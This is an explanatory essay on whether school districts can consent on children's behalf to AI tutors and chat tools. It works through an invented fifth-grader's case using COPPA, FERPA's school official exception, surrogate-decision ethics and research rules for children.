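# Institutional Proxy Consent When Schools Deploy AI Systems on Children

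## What happens when a school agrees to an AI system for its students

In the United States, a school district usually decides whether children use an AI system at school. It chooses the product, accepts the supplier's terms and sets up the accounts. The supplier then collects some of what each child types, says and clicks. Parents may learn of this afterwards or not at all. Proxy consent is when one party consents for another who cannot consent or is not asked. A parent gives it by signing a form for a child's school trip, and under federal guidance a school can count as doing something similar when it accepts a software company's terms for a class of ten-year-olds. How far a school's consent extends is harder to determine when the software is an AI system, because the companies behind it may have several uses for the data.

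### The parties and the products

The child uses the software and the parent is responsible for the child, but neither normally deals with the vendor, the company that supplies the software. The district agrees to the vendor's terms by signing a contract or clicking "accept", and the teacher decides from day to day when the class uses the program. The vendor also has its own suppliers. A cloud company typically stores the data, and a separate developer often provides the language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) that writes the replies children see. The district may have no terms with these suppliers.

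AI products in schools in 2026 fall roughly into four kinds. Chat assistants such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot answer whatever a user types. Reading and maths tutors set exercises and respond to a child's answers. Monitoring software scans activity on school accounts and devices for signs of danger, such as a search about self-harm. AI also comes built into search engines and office software that schools have used for years.

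The Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), an association of school technology staff, surveyed 607 district technology leaders between January and March for its *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). Of these, 53% reported initiatives to give teachers office suites with AI such as Gemini or Copilot, 41% reported AI platforms for teaching and learning, and 38% said their districts used AI tools to monitor student safety.

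When AI is built into a tool, it can be hard to tell when anyone agreed to it. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) found in a survey covering the 2024-25 school year that 24% of teachers had seen AI added automatically to a tool they already used. A district that approved a word processor in 2019 may now have a chat assistant in it without having chosen one.

In November 2026, Google announced that students on its classroom software would lose access to Google search unless their school system opted in to AI, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Google has said it cannot take AI out of its search products. Los Angeles switched off the AI summaries in Google searches on school-issued devices that month. On December 1, parents from eight states sued for an order removing Gemini from Google's education products. Google responds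 that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms.

### How many children this concerns

School-issued devices came first, and most of the growth followed the closure of schools in 2020. By the start of the 2021-22 school year, 96% of public schools reported having given devices to students who needed them (Gecker, 2026, *Techlash grows in education*). According to CoSN's 2026 figures, reported by the trade publication K-12 Dive, 78% of districts have a device for every child from kindergarten to second grade, 84% in grades three to five, 90% in middle school and 88% in high school. These figures include districts that let children bring their own devices. CoSN's 2020 figure for elementary schools was 43%, but it measured the share of students rather than districts, so the real rise may be smaller or larger than the two numbers suggest.

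Some districts have begun to cut back on classroom screen use for the youngest children. Langreo (2026) reports in *How Much Time Are Students Spending on Tech in Classrooms?* that Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, has ended it in kindergarten and first grade and capped it in the higher grades, and that at least 17 states have passed or are considering limits on technology during school hours.

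Far fewer schools provide AI for their students than provide laptops. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 teachers in April and May, 21% said their school provided AI software for students and 44% said it provided some for teachers. Asked about a typical week, 56% said their students didn't use AI in the classroom at all, and 14% said students used it on all five days.

The 21% looks low beside the 41% of districts that told CoSN they had AI teaching platforms, but both figures can be right. CoSN's survey counts a district if it has an initiative anywhere in its schools, even though the platform may be for teachers only and some initiatives may still have been at the planning stage. Teachers may also overlook AI built into a familiar program. The teachers' figure is probably the closer guide to how many children schools have signed up, though it is also indirect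 because it measures a share of teachers.

Surveys of teachers' own use give higher numbers. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that 59% of educators used AI tools last year, and 62% of the teachers in the Ipsos poll had used AI for their work. Use may have stopped rising, since *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that it held steady among educators over the past year. Laird and colleagues published a figure of 85% for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, but they asked a different question. They counted any teacher who had used AI in at least one of a long list of ways, and they surveyed only teachers of grades 6 to 12.

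Many teenagers use AI for schoolwork. A Pew Research Center survey found that 54% of those aged 13 to 17 did in the fall of 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), and a survey in Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) put the share at 70% the following August. Much of this use is probably homework done on personal accounts, without any agreement by the school, so neither figure measures how many children use AI under a school's contract. Neither survey included children as young as ten.

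According to the parents' lawsuit against Google, more than 150 million students worldwide use Google products in schools, and about 80% of American classrooms use Chromebooks, Google's low-cost laptops. Not all of those students have AI switched on. In September 2026, New York and Los Angeles, the two largest districts, each announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or speech.

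### A ten-year-old and a reading tutor

Owen is an invented ten-year-old in an invented district. He is in fifth grade and has a school laptop. In June the district's curriculum office asks for an AI reading tutor. The technology director reads the vendor's privacy policy and accepts the vendor's terms on its website. In August the district uploads a class list with names, student numbers and last year's reading scores. Owen's teacher, who had no part in the purchase, finds the tutor on her screen in the first week of term and assigns it for twenty minutes a day.

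Owen puts on headphones and reads aloud a story about a lost dog. The software compares his reading with the text, marks "thorough" as misread and gives him the word again. A chat window then opens with a question about why the girl in the story kept the dog's collar. Owen types that his dad took their dog when he moved out. The log now includes his family's separation, which the exercise did not require and the vendor had not particularly wanted to know.

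The log also holds the recording of his voice, a transcript, the tutor's replies and his scores. Alongside these the software keeps telemetry, meaning data about its own use: when Owen logged in, how long he paused before typing, which buttons he pressed, what kind of laptop he has, whether the program crashed. (Some contracts reserve the word for data stripped of identifying details.)

A log like this is well within what schools and vendors now expect AI products to gather. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) describes an agreement that Microsoft reached in September with a training academy that the American Federation of Teachers founded with three AI companies. The agreement defines student data to include prompts, memory files and finished work, as well as keystrokes and eye-tracking where these could identify a student.

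Owen's data passes through several companies. The recording goes to the vendor's servers, which a cloud company runs. The vendor sends his typed answer, with some of the conversation before it, to the developer of the language model, which returns its reply through the vendor. A summary appears on the teacher's screen. Each company may keep a copy for as long as its terms allow, and those terms can differ.

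His mother learns about the tutor from the packet that comes home in September. One page lists forty approved programs, with a web address for each privacy policy. The tutor appears there as "adaptive literacy support". Nobody asks her to sign anything. Another district might have sent a separate letter about the tutor, a permission form, or nothing.

### Three uses of the same data

The vendor can do three things with what Owen said and typed, and much of the disagreement over school AI is about which of them the district agreed to.

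The first use is running the service. The tutoring software can't work unless it processes Owen's voice to find the words he missed and keeps his scores to choose the next day's story.

Improving the vendor's product is a looser category. Engineers might read crash reports, or rewrite a paragraph that thousands of children give up on. They might also use recordings of children, including Owen, to adjust the tutor's speech recognition. Adjusting the speech recognition is training, which means using data to set or adjust the parameters of an AI model, even though the result goes back into the same reading tutor. Owen may benefit from it, probably after he has moved on to another grade. Some people object to using schoolchildren for this purpose. Three members of Congress who asked federal agencies to investigate Google called pupils "guinea pigs" and complained that the company was still refining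 its Guided Learning feature while the pupils were using it.

The third use is training a general-purpose AI model on Owen's sentences, or his voice, which the developer then sells to law firms, retailers and anyone else. The tutor works just as well without this use of his data, and Owen benefits from it no more than any member of the public does.

Contracts separate these uses, though not always cleanly. Sparks reports that the Microsoft agreement lets the company use telemetry with identifying details removed for debugging, for security and to "improve products", but not to train AI models, advertise or build profiles of students. This distinction is workable for a word processor but harder to maintain for a product that consists mostly of a model, since training the model is one of the main ways to improve the product. A parent who reads that a vendor uses data "to improve our services"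 cannot tell whether that includes training.

### Consent, proxy consent and disclosure without consent

Owen's data could have reached the vendor lawfully by three routes, and people in schools tend to call all of them consent.

One route is parental consent. By default, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires an online service to get a parent's consent before it collects data from a child under 13. The vendor would tell Owen's mother what it collects and why, and she would say yes or no for her son.

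On another route, usually called school authorization, the school consents in the parent's place. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces COPPA, has accepted this practice in its guidance where the data serves an educational purpose. The district consents once for every child on the list. A parent already consents on a child's behalf, so the school is acting as a proxy for another proxy, and nobody has asked Owen.

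The remaining route involves no consent. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) ordinarily requires a school to get a parent's permission before it shares a child's education records with an outsider. Under the law's school official exception, a school may share records without that permission with its own staff and with outside companies that do the school's work. If the vendor qualifies, the district can send it Owen's reading scores much as it would give them to a new reading teacher. Because the exception removes the need for his mother's agreement, the district has not agreed on her behalf.

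A single product can involve both laws. FERPA covers the district's upload of the class list, which is a disclosure of school records. The recording that the vendor takes directly from a ten-year-old is the kind of collection COPPA covers. When Owen turns 13, COPPA no longer applies to him, so federal law no longer requires anyone's consent to the collection.

A teacher may also need the district's approval before sharing student work with an AI system. Anthropic launched a version of its Claude models for teachers in the summer of 2026 and promised not to train on what they typed. In August it clarified that, despite this promise, teachers who uploaded student work without further approval from their district might still breach FERPA.

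The word "consent" suggests that a person with the right to refuse was asked and agreed, which did not happen on the FERPA route. People use the word loosely because the three routes look the same from a classroom, where an adult accepts some terms, the account opens and the child starts reading. "We have consent for that app" is also a short way to say that somebody has checked.

If Owen's mother phones the district to say she never agreed to the tutor, the right answer depends on the legal basis the district used. If the district had relied on her own consent, her call would mean that it had none. If it consented for her under COPPA, she can ask whether the vendor's uses are educational ones that a school may authorize, and she would have most reason to question the training of a general-purpose model. If it shared his scores under FERPA's exception, it did not need her agreement, and she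 has to argue that the vendor was not doing the school's work.

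## When one party may consent for another

The law determines which arguments Owen's mother can make, but not whether the district had the moral right to decide for her son, since a lawful decision can still wrong someone. For decades, philosophers have studied deciding on another person's behalf, mostly in medicine, where doctors often need decisions about patients who can't decide for themselves.

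### What consent does

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, quoted on the blog barnoldlaw (2019), observes that it turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) describes this effect as releasing other people from duties. For example, a host who invites guests releases them from their duty to stay out of the house.

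Consent is unnecessary for an act that would wrong nobody without it. *Consent in Clinical Research* explains that valid consent waives a right, so a researcher who would infringe no right doesn't need consent. Schools rely on this reasoning every day. Owen's teacher marks his essays without asking his mother, because marking is part of teaching him, and the district can argue that an AI tutor that listens to him read is no different. This is a good argument for running the service, but a weaker one for training a general-purpose model, because the developer then takes something from Owen that teaching him did not require. To defend that use in the same way, the district would have to show that children have no claim over what companies do with their words.

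The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out seven rationales that philosophers have offered for requiring consent in medicine. Autonomy has been the leading one since the 1970s, but it fits a ten-year-old like Owen badly, because he can't yet make an autonomous decision about a software contract. Several of the others still apply. Someone who can refuse for him can protect his welfare against companies that have less reason to care about it. A duty to explain and ask makes deceit harder, and the power to refuse keeps him from falling under a vendor's arbitrary control. These are reasons to give someone a veto on Owen's behalf, but they don't show that it has to be his mother.

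### How a proxy should decide

Medical ethics has two standards for a surrogate, the person who decides for a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines substituted judgment as choosing what the patient would have wanted if able to decide. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would be good for the patient. Substituted judgment normally takes priority for adults who have lost the capacity to decide, because they have a record of past choices and values. Children have never had that capacity, so on the usual view there are no earlier competent choices to go by, and the best interests standard applies.

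This still leaves room for differences between children. According to the same entry, a child may have values of his own even if he can't follow a complicated choice, and a surrogate should take them seriously without always giving way to them. Owen might hate the thought of his teacher reading about his father and the dog. Whoever decides what is good for him should take that into account, even though he has never heard of a data retention policy.

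A mother probably knows what is good for her own child. A technology director, who is choosing for several thousand children at once, doesn't, and has to ask what is good for children of that age in general. For most of them, a decent AI reading tutor with tight limits on data is probably good. For a child whose family is hiding from a violent parent, the tutor's logs could be dangerous.

A public body applying the best-interests standard can also consider other concerns. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration", which a government can weigh against others, including cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that the United States has not ratified the convention.

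### Six conditions for proxy consent

*Deciding for Others* (Buchanan and Brock, 1986) separates the principles for choosing a surrogate from those that should guide the surrogate's decisions. This distinction gives two conditions for proxy consent: authority and loyalty. Four more come from the general literature on consent, on the assumption that consent given for someone else should meet at least the standards of consent given for oneself.

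A proxy has authority if it has the standing to decide. Families often act for a patient without anyone asking why they may. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, observes that this goes smoothly while everyone agrees on the surrogate and the decision, but that once a conflict arises, someone needs to explain why the family has authority. A school district likewise needs to explain its authority to consent for a child when a parent objects.

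The loyalty condition requires the proxy to act for the child's good, and it applies to parents too. Vallentyne (2003), in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing*, argues that people who hold rights over a child's upbringing must ensure that it is in the child's best interest for them to hold those rights. The law of fiduciaries, who manage something for another's benefit, offers a stricter model, under which a trustee ordinarily may not profit from the role. Pike (2020), in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights*, doubts that even parents fit this model, because it is unclear who grants the trust, how trustees are selected and who the beneficiaries are. A district can answer the first two questions more easily than a parent can, since state law creates it and voters usually elect its board. The beneficiary is harder to identify, because the district serves every student and also answers to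 taxpayers.

A proxy also needs information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent describes three legal standards for how much: what professionals customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would. The Common Rule, the main federal policy on research with human subjects, uses the reasonable-person standard (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). Philosophers disagree about whether people must understand what they are told or only have a fair chance to. Some argue that a patient who ignores a clear explanation has still consented, because the neglect is the patient's own. That argument doesn't transfer well to a proxy, because Owen bears the consequences if the technology director skims the vendor's policy.

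The consent must be voluntary. In *Consent*, Simmons (1998) takes this to rule out coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage. Google announced that students would lose its search engine unless their school system opted in to AI. This is a hard case because a district can refuse, but its classes may already depend on the search engine.

Consent is limited in scope because people agree to an act under a particular description. A patient who agrees to a blood test for anemia has not agreed to a genetic study of the same sample. Likewise, a district that accepts a reading tutor has not agreed to the training of a general-purpose model unless the terms described it. Simmons adds that some agreements, such as an agreement to become a slave, bind nobody because of their content. The limits on a proxy are presumably tighter, since adults may take risks for themselves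 that they may not take on a child's behalf.

The last condition is that consent can be revoked. Patients may refuse a treatment they have accepted before, and research participants may leave a study at any point. Children have a further claim because a proxy's authority over them is temporary. When a child in a study reaches the age of consent, HHS guidance generally requires researchers to get that person's own consent before they continue to use identifiable data. A district can cancel its subscription to the tutor, but canceling may not undo any training already done.

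### The case for the school

The strongest argument for the district's authority starts from the premise that public education is a collective project. In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political philosopher Amy Gutmann argued that parents, citizens and professional educators should share authority over schooling. Florida International University's *A Quick Introduction to "Deliberative Democracy" and Democratic Education* quotes a passage on citizens' right to deliberate together about how to educate future citizens. A community could hardly run a common school if every family could veto every tool.

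Gutmann put limits on this authority. *Republican Citizenship* (Sherry, 1988), a review of the book, explains that under the principle of nonrepression, a community may not stifle children's critical faculties. Under nondiscrimination, it may not shut some children out of an education adequate for citizenship. *Democracy & democratic education* (Gutmann, 1993) names democratic deliberation as a third principle, and many software decisions, including the one about Owen's tutor, involve very little of it. The district can reply that elected boards delegate thousands of decisions and that no one expects a vote on each workbook. That reply is reasonable if the board has set a policy on children's data for the director to apply, but much less so if the vendor's terms are the only policy.

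A much older argument is that a school gets its power from parents. Under the doctrine of in loco parentis, Latin for "in the place of a parent", parents who send a child to school delegate part of their role to it. William Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century *Commentaries on the Laws of England* shaped American law, wrote that a schoolmaster receives as much of the parent's power "as may be necessary to answer the purposes for which he is employed". On this account, the district can agree to the tutor for the same reason a teacher can keep Owen in at recess.

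The doctrine has weakened since then. Blackstone was describing a father who hired a tutor and could dismiss him, whereas school attendance is now compulsory and many families can't afford an alternative to the local public school. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), a case about the search of a student's purse, the Supreme Court held that school officials act as representatives of the state and not merely as stand-ins for parents. The idea of delegation still survives. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), Justice Samuel Alito reasoned in a concurrence that parents who enroll a child in public school consent on the child's behalf to some loss of free speech, and asked how much authority they had implicitly delegated. Parents also have constitutional rights over their children's upbringing, but even without those, a school could use delegated authority only for the purpose for which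 parents delegated it.

Districts can also claim expertise. A technology office can compare vendors, read a security report and negotiate better terms, which few parents have the time or training to do. But expertise alone rarely gives anyone the final say. A patient may overrule their doctors, partly because patients usually know more about what matters to them. Owen's mother has no special insight into whether the vendor encrypts its recordings properly, but the district's technical expertise doesn't help it answer the personal question of whether a company should keep a sentence about her separation.

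The practical argument may persuade more people than any of these. With forty approved programs and twenty-five children in a class, asking each family about each program would mean a thousand decisions for one classroom. Some forms would never come back, often because a parent works nights or doesn't read English well, and those children would sit with a worksheet while the others used the tutor. This would be unfair to children whose parents had no objection, and Gutmann's nondiscrimination principle would count against it if they missed much of their education as a result.

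But the burden depends on what the vendor wants to do. The district needs a single answer on classroom use because the children are learning together, while families can answer separately on training a general-purpose model, since the tutor works without that training. If asking families about training is too much trouble, the district can refuse it for everyone and send no forms.

### The case against the school

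Critics argue that authority over teaching doesn't extend to commercial use. Blackstone's limit supports them, because a schoolmaster's purpose is to teach, not to help a company build a product for other customers. The best reply is that schools have always dealt with businesses. Publishers profit from textbooks and revise them after hearing which chapters confused people. Owen's tutor works as well as it does because earlier children stumbled over the same words, so Owen may owe similar help to later children. This is a fair defense of improving the tutor, within limits. It is a weaker defense of improving a model that the developer also sells to law firms, because the benefit then goes to people outside the group of children who contributed.

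The district also has a conflict of interest. Weak data terms may bring cheaper software, and the official who is supposed to protect Owen also has a budget to balance. The district can answer that nobody pockets the savings, which may pay for a reading specialist, and that parents trade data for free apps too. This answers a charge of corruption but doesn't remove the conflict, because Owen gives up the data while the whole district shares the savings, and no one at the negotiation has the job of speaking for him.

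Federal research rules address a similar problem for wards, children in the care of the state or another institution. Some of the riskier studies may include a ward only if the child has an advocate with no other tie to the research, the investigators or the guardian organization. HHS requires this advocate in addition to anyone acting as guardian or in loco parentis. The child's protection therefore does not depend on an institution's good intentions, even where the institution has taken on the parent's role.

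The third objection concerns the adult Owen will become. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) quotes the phrase "autonomy rights in escrow" for some rights that a child can't use yet, which adults must keep intact until the child grows up. Feinberg's example is the right to walk, which someone could violate in advance by cutting off an infant's legs. Control over one's own history might be another such right. At eighteen Owen may not want a company to hold recordings of him stumbling over words, and by then it will be too late to refuse.

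Millum, in *No right to an open future*, replies that there is no distinct right of this kind, and that whatever is sound in such claims rests on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. It is also hard to say what closes off a future. The idea has mostly been used in debates over genetic selection, and *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* reports that philosophers in those debates disagree widely about which interventions threaten an open future. One child's sentence among billions in a training set probably doesn't limit that child's future, but a lasting record of Owen's reading difficulties under his name might limit his if a college or an employer saw it. Millum's reply does little to weaken the objection here, because Owen's interest in leaving fifth grade behind is reason enough to delete the record.

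### Whether parental consent would be better

Many privacy scholars think poorly of both parental and district consent, though much of this argument assumes that a parent's consent is genuine and the district's is a substitute for it. The law professor Daniel Solove uses the term "privacy self-management" for the approach in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argues that such consent is often not meaningful, and that the costs and benefits of data use are better judged cumulatively than one individual at a time. Owen's mother could read forty privacy policies and still not know what the forty companies could learn by combining their data.

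Her refusal might not protect him either. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum described a "tyranny of the minority", in which the few people who agree to share their data reveal enough for a company to draw conclusions about everyone else. If the families of twenty children in Owen's class agree and his mother doesn't, the vendor could still learn from those twenty which pauses tend to go with dyslexia, and anyone who later had a recording of Owen could apply the result to him. Salomé Viljoen generalizes this point in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), arguing that much of the value and harm of data comes from what it reveals about people who resemble each other, so decisions about it affect whole groups and call for collective institutions.

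On that view, the district's decision is easier to understand as public authorization than as consent. A public body uses its legal powers to permit something for everyone it serves, much as a city approves a bus route. People ask whether the city had the power to approve the route, gave its reasons in public and can be held to its promises, but nobody claims that each resident agreed to it. European data protection law already has a legal basis for public tasks separate from consent. A district that described its decision this way would at least stop implying that Owen's mother had agreed.

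The danger is that "authorization" becomes a more convenient name for the same click on a website. A parent who can be outvoted has less protection than one who can refuse, and oversight by officials doesn't fully replace the power to refuse. Similarly, the Stanford entry on consent notes that people still expect doctors to ask patients even when the doctors work under close supervision. Solove sees a dilemma, because overriding people's choices for their own good denies them control even more directly than poor consent does. His later article *Murky Consent*, according to a summary quoted by Schneier (2024) in *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation*, proposes as a compromise that consent should confer less legitimacy and that organizations relying on it should have duties they can't escape by pointing to it.

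That compromise suits schools fairly well. The district can authorize the tutor for the whole class, and the vendor owes Owen security and restraint regardless of what anyone has signed. Most of the six conditions still make sense as tests of a public decision, with open deliberation partly replacing individual choice. The change of label does not widen the district's authority. Its public task is education, and supplying training data to the software industry does not seem to fall within that task, even if the board approves it in an open vote.

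### If a product test counted as research

Medical and social researchers have worked with a mixed system of this kind for decades. Federal rules allow some studies of children without anyone's consent, require permission for others, and specify who decides. The rules for children, Subpart D of the federal regulations on human research, date from 1983 and cover research that HHS conducts or supports. They normally don't cover a vendor that pays to test its own product, so the comparison is moral rather than legal.

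Suppose the vendor wants to know whether more encouraging hints help children through hard paragraphs. For six weeks it gives the new hints to half of Owen's class and the old ones to the rest, then compares the two groups' comprehension scores. HHS guidance on quality improvement, written for health care, lists, in order, the questions to ask.

The first question is whether the activity is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital is not doing research when it adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then counts the errors, but it may be when it introduces an untested treatment partly to gather evidence on how well it works. Similarly, counting the tutor's crashes is ordinary maintenance, but the hint test could be research if the vendor hopes to learn something about how children read. Whether the vendor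 plans to publish doesn't determine whether the test is research.

The next question is whether the research involves human subjects. The hint test does, because the vendor changes what the children see in order to study the result. Training a model on old transcripts falls outside the definition if the vendor collected them during normal tutoring and the people doing the training can't readily tell whose words they are. At this stage, then, research ethics offers a district little protection against training on de-identified data.

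Some research with human subjects is exempt, including research in schools on normal educational practices that is unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn. This exemption applies to children and covers most comparisons of teaching techniques. Fresno State's *Educational Settings Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written by a university review committee, defines normal practices as established teaching methods, curriculum content and commonly accepted classroom management. A new style of hint might qualify. An AI chat that asks a ten-year-old open-ended questions about a story is harder to call established, though this gets easier each year as more schools adopt such chats.

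If the federal rules cover the vendor and no exemption applies, an institutional review board reviews the study. The Common Rule requires the board to have at least five members, one from outside the institution, and bars anyone with a conflicting interest from reviewing the project except to provide information. The board classifies research with children by risk. The hint test would probably qualify as minimal risk, which means risk no greater than a child encounters in daily life or routine examinations.

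If a study poses more than minimal risk, the board asks whether the child stands to benefit directly. If so, the benefit must justify the risk and compare well with the alternatives. If not, the risk may be only slightly more than minimal, and the study must be likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition that the child has. If the board found more than minimal risk in a project to train a general-purpose model on identifiable recordings, the project would have great trouble meeting that test. The remaining option is to appeal to the Secretary of HHS, who may approve research on a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare after consulting experts and the public.

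Parents then have to give permission. Subpart D defines a parent as a child's biological or adoptive parent, and a guardian as someone authorized by state or local law to consent to the child's general medical care. A school district is ordinarily neither. One parent's permission is enough for minimal-risk studies and for those that may benefit the child directly, while the other categories normally require permission from both parents. Researchers must explain the study's purpose and foreseeable risks, and state that refusing carries no penalty. If they collect identifiable information, they must also say whether researchers might remove the names and reuse the data later without asking again. The September packet sent to Owen's mother contained none of this information.

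If the board judges children of Owen's age capable of answering, someone also has to ask him. Assent means affirmative agreement. Under HHS guidance, complying with directions is not enough, so putting on the headphones because the teacher said so wouldn't count. A child who can't follow all the details should still be told what taking part will be like. If the board requires assent and Owen says no, his refusal prevails even if his mother has said yes. In the guidance's example of a school study on children's responses to music, researchers could ask the children first and send a permission request home with those who were willing.

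The board can waive parental permission. For the most general waiver, it must find that the risk is minimal, that the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, that any identifiable data the study uses is needed in that form, and that the waiver won't harm the children's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, families receive more information afterwards. Separate waivers exist for studies in which parental permission would not reasonably protect the children, such as research on abuse, and for studies of public benefit programs that state or local officials run or approve. A district might try to bring a school reading program under the public benefit waiver.

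The vendor could well get its waiver for the hint test, and Owen's mother might not hear about the test until it was over. But the vendor would first have to persuade a board with no stake in the product, and the board would have to record its reasons. By contrast, the district accepted the tutor after one employee read a privacy policy and clicked to agree.

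## How FERPA lets a school share records without consent

Owen's district uploaded its class list to the tutor's vendor without asking his mother. FERPA governs such disclosures at any school that receives money from the federal Department of Education, as almost every public school does.

By default, a school needs a parent's written consent to share a student's records, a rule that would have forbidden the upload. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide for Congress, *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), parents may also inspect their children's records within 45 days of asking and challenge anything inaccurate. These rights pass to the student at 18.

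FERPA defines an education record as material that contains information directly related to a student and is maintained by a school or by a person acting for the school. The last phrase matters for AI products because the vendor creates most of the data itself. Owen's district never held the recording of him reading aloud, but if the vendor acts for the district, the recording can still be an education record, with the same protection as the reading scores the district uploaded.

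### The school official test

Congress attached a list of exceptions to FERPA's consent requirement. As written in the statute, the school official exception covers a school's own officials, including teachers, if the school has determined that they have a legitimate educational interest. The statute doesn't mention contractors in this exception, but the Department of Education had long interpreted it to include them, and in December 2008 it wrote that interpretation into its regulations.

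Some commenters objected that the draft undermined the statute's plain language. The department replied in the Federal Register (2008) that FERPA already covered records held by a person "acting for" a school. It added that two of the law's sponsors had spoken in 1974 of records kept by a school "or by one of its agents".

The test is in section 99.31(a)(1) of Title 34 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). Its first condition is that the company must perform a service or function for which the school would otherwise use employees. The department wanted to keep the exception from covering every vendor. It gave the example of an insurance company that offers students a discount on car insurance. The school can't give that company student ID numbers, because selling insurance is not a school function. But the school need not have used employees for the work before, so a district may send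 records to an outside law firm even if it has never employed a lawyer.

The school must also directly control how the company uses and maintains the records. Commenters asked what this meant for email run by Google or Microsoft. The department answered that a school must be able to control how the company keeps, uses and passes on the records, and that schools buying such services should make this clear in their contracts. But it declined to require a contract in every case, partly because parent volunteers can also count as school officials. A school also doesn't have to verify that a company has the resources to keep records safe.

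Direct control therefore depends largely on the wording of the terms. In its 2014 guidance on online educational services, the department accepted that a signed contract can establish control and that, in some cases, a vendor's own terms of service can too. Owen's technology director may have met the condition by clicking "accept", provided the terms limited the vendor to using the records for the district's purposes. Calling this control is strange, since the vendor wrote the terms and may be able to change them.

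Under section 99.33, the company may use the records only for the purpose for which the school disclosed them. It may not pass them on without consent unless it does so on the school's behalf and under another FERPA exception. According to the 2014 guidance, this generally bars the company from selling the records or reusing them for something else.

The school must also decide that the company has a legitimate educational interest in the particular records it receives. Department guidance describes this as needing to review a record to fulfill a professional responsibility. The tutor needs Owen's reading level to choose a story but has no evident need for his disciplinary file. A district that sends its whole student database for convenience would have trouble meeting this condition.

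Finally, the school's annual notice to parents must give its criteria for who counts as a school official and what counts as a legitimate educational interest. The notice can cover contractors in general terms, and the school doesn't have to name the companies or log what it sent them. One commenter asked for an audit trail like the one in medical privacy law, but the department called such record-keeping "overly burdensome and unworkable". Owen's mother received a list of forty programs, which is more than FERPA requires.

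### Applying the test to the reading tutor

Running the service passes fairly easily, because a reading teacher or an aide would otherwise listen to the child read and correct mistakes. The weak point is the language model's developer, which receives part of Owen's conversation. The vendor may send it on the district's behalf if the developer also fits an exception and uses the text only to write the tutor's replies. A district that doesn't know which developer is involved can't really claim to control what the developer does with the text.

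Product improvement is harder to classify. Repairing a crash is part of providing the service. If the vendor uses Owen's recordings to adjust its speech recognition, it can argue that hearing children correctly is also part of the service, and that human reading teachers improve with every class they teach. FERPA doesn't stop teachers from learning this way, and department guidance even allows school staff to disclose what they know from personal observation rather than from a record. But the vendor is learning from stored recordings, and the improved product goes to all its customers. In 2008 a commenter worried that contractors serving many schools would use the schools' records for activities unrelated to the service. The department responded that recipients may use records only for the purposes the school specified.

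Much depends on how the district described the service. If the agreement covers keeping this tutor accurate for children like Owen, the vendor has a reasonable case for adjusting the tutor's speech recognition. If it refers only to improving "our products", the vendor could also use that wording to justify building something the district never bought.

Training a general-purpose model on identifiable records fails the test, because no district would otherwise employ people to build a language model for law firms and retailers. Listing training among the purposes of the disclosure would not change this. The limit on reuse might then permit training, since it ties the company to whatever purposes the school specified, but the company would still have to be performing a school function. The department justified the whole exception by saying that contractors act for the school and are not merely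 selling to it. To train such a model on Owen's records, the vendor would need written consent from his mother or would have to remove everything that identifies him.

### Direct control after training

Before training, the district can tell the vendor to stop using Owen's recording, delete it, or give his mother a copy. Training makes small changes to a very large number of parameters, and usually no particular group of them corresponds to one child, so the vendor couldn't show his mother which part of the model came from him. The vendor can still delete the recording after training, but that doesn't undo its effect on the model. Retraining the model without the recording would, though few vendors would do this at one family's request.

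A vendor could argue that the model isn't an education record, because its parameters aren't directly related to Owen, so the district has nothing left to control. This may be correct if the model can't reproduce anything about him, and researchers have run experiments to test whether models can do this. But the vendor still needed permission to train the model, because the training used education records. In practice, a district can control training only before it starts, so the limits have to be in the agreement when the district accepts it.

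### Prompts, logs and the meaning of "maintained"

The school official test matters only if the data is an education record. The Supreme Court considered that definition in *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), where students graded each other's papers and called out the results to the teacher. The Court rejected the plaintiffs' argument that this disclosed education records without consent, because nobody was yet "maintaining" the grades. It suggested that the word described records "kept in a filing cabinet in a records room" or on "a permanent secure database". The Court limited its decision to grades that a teacher had not yet collected and recorded, and left open whether FERPA protects graded assignments once students hand them in.

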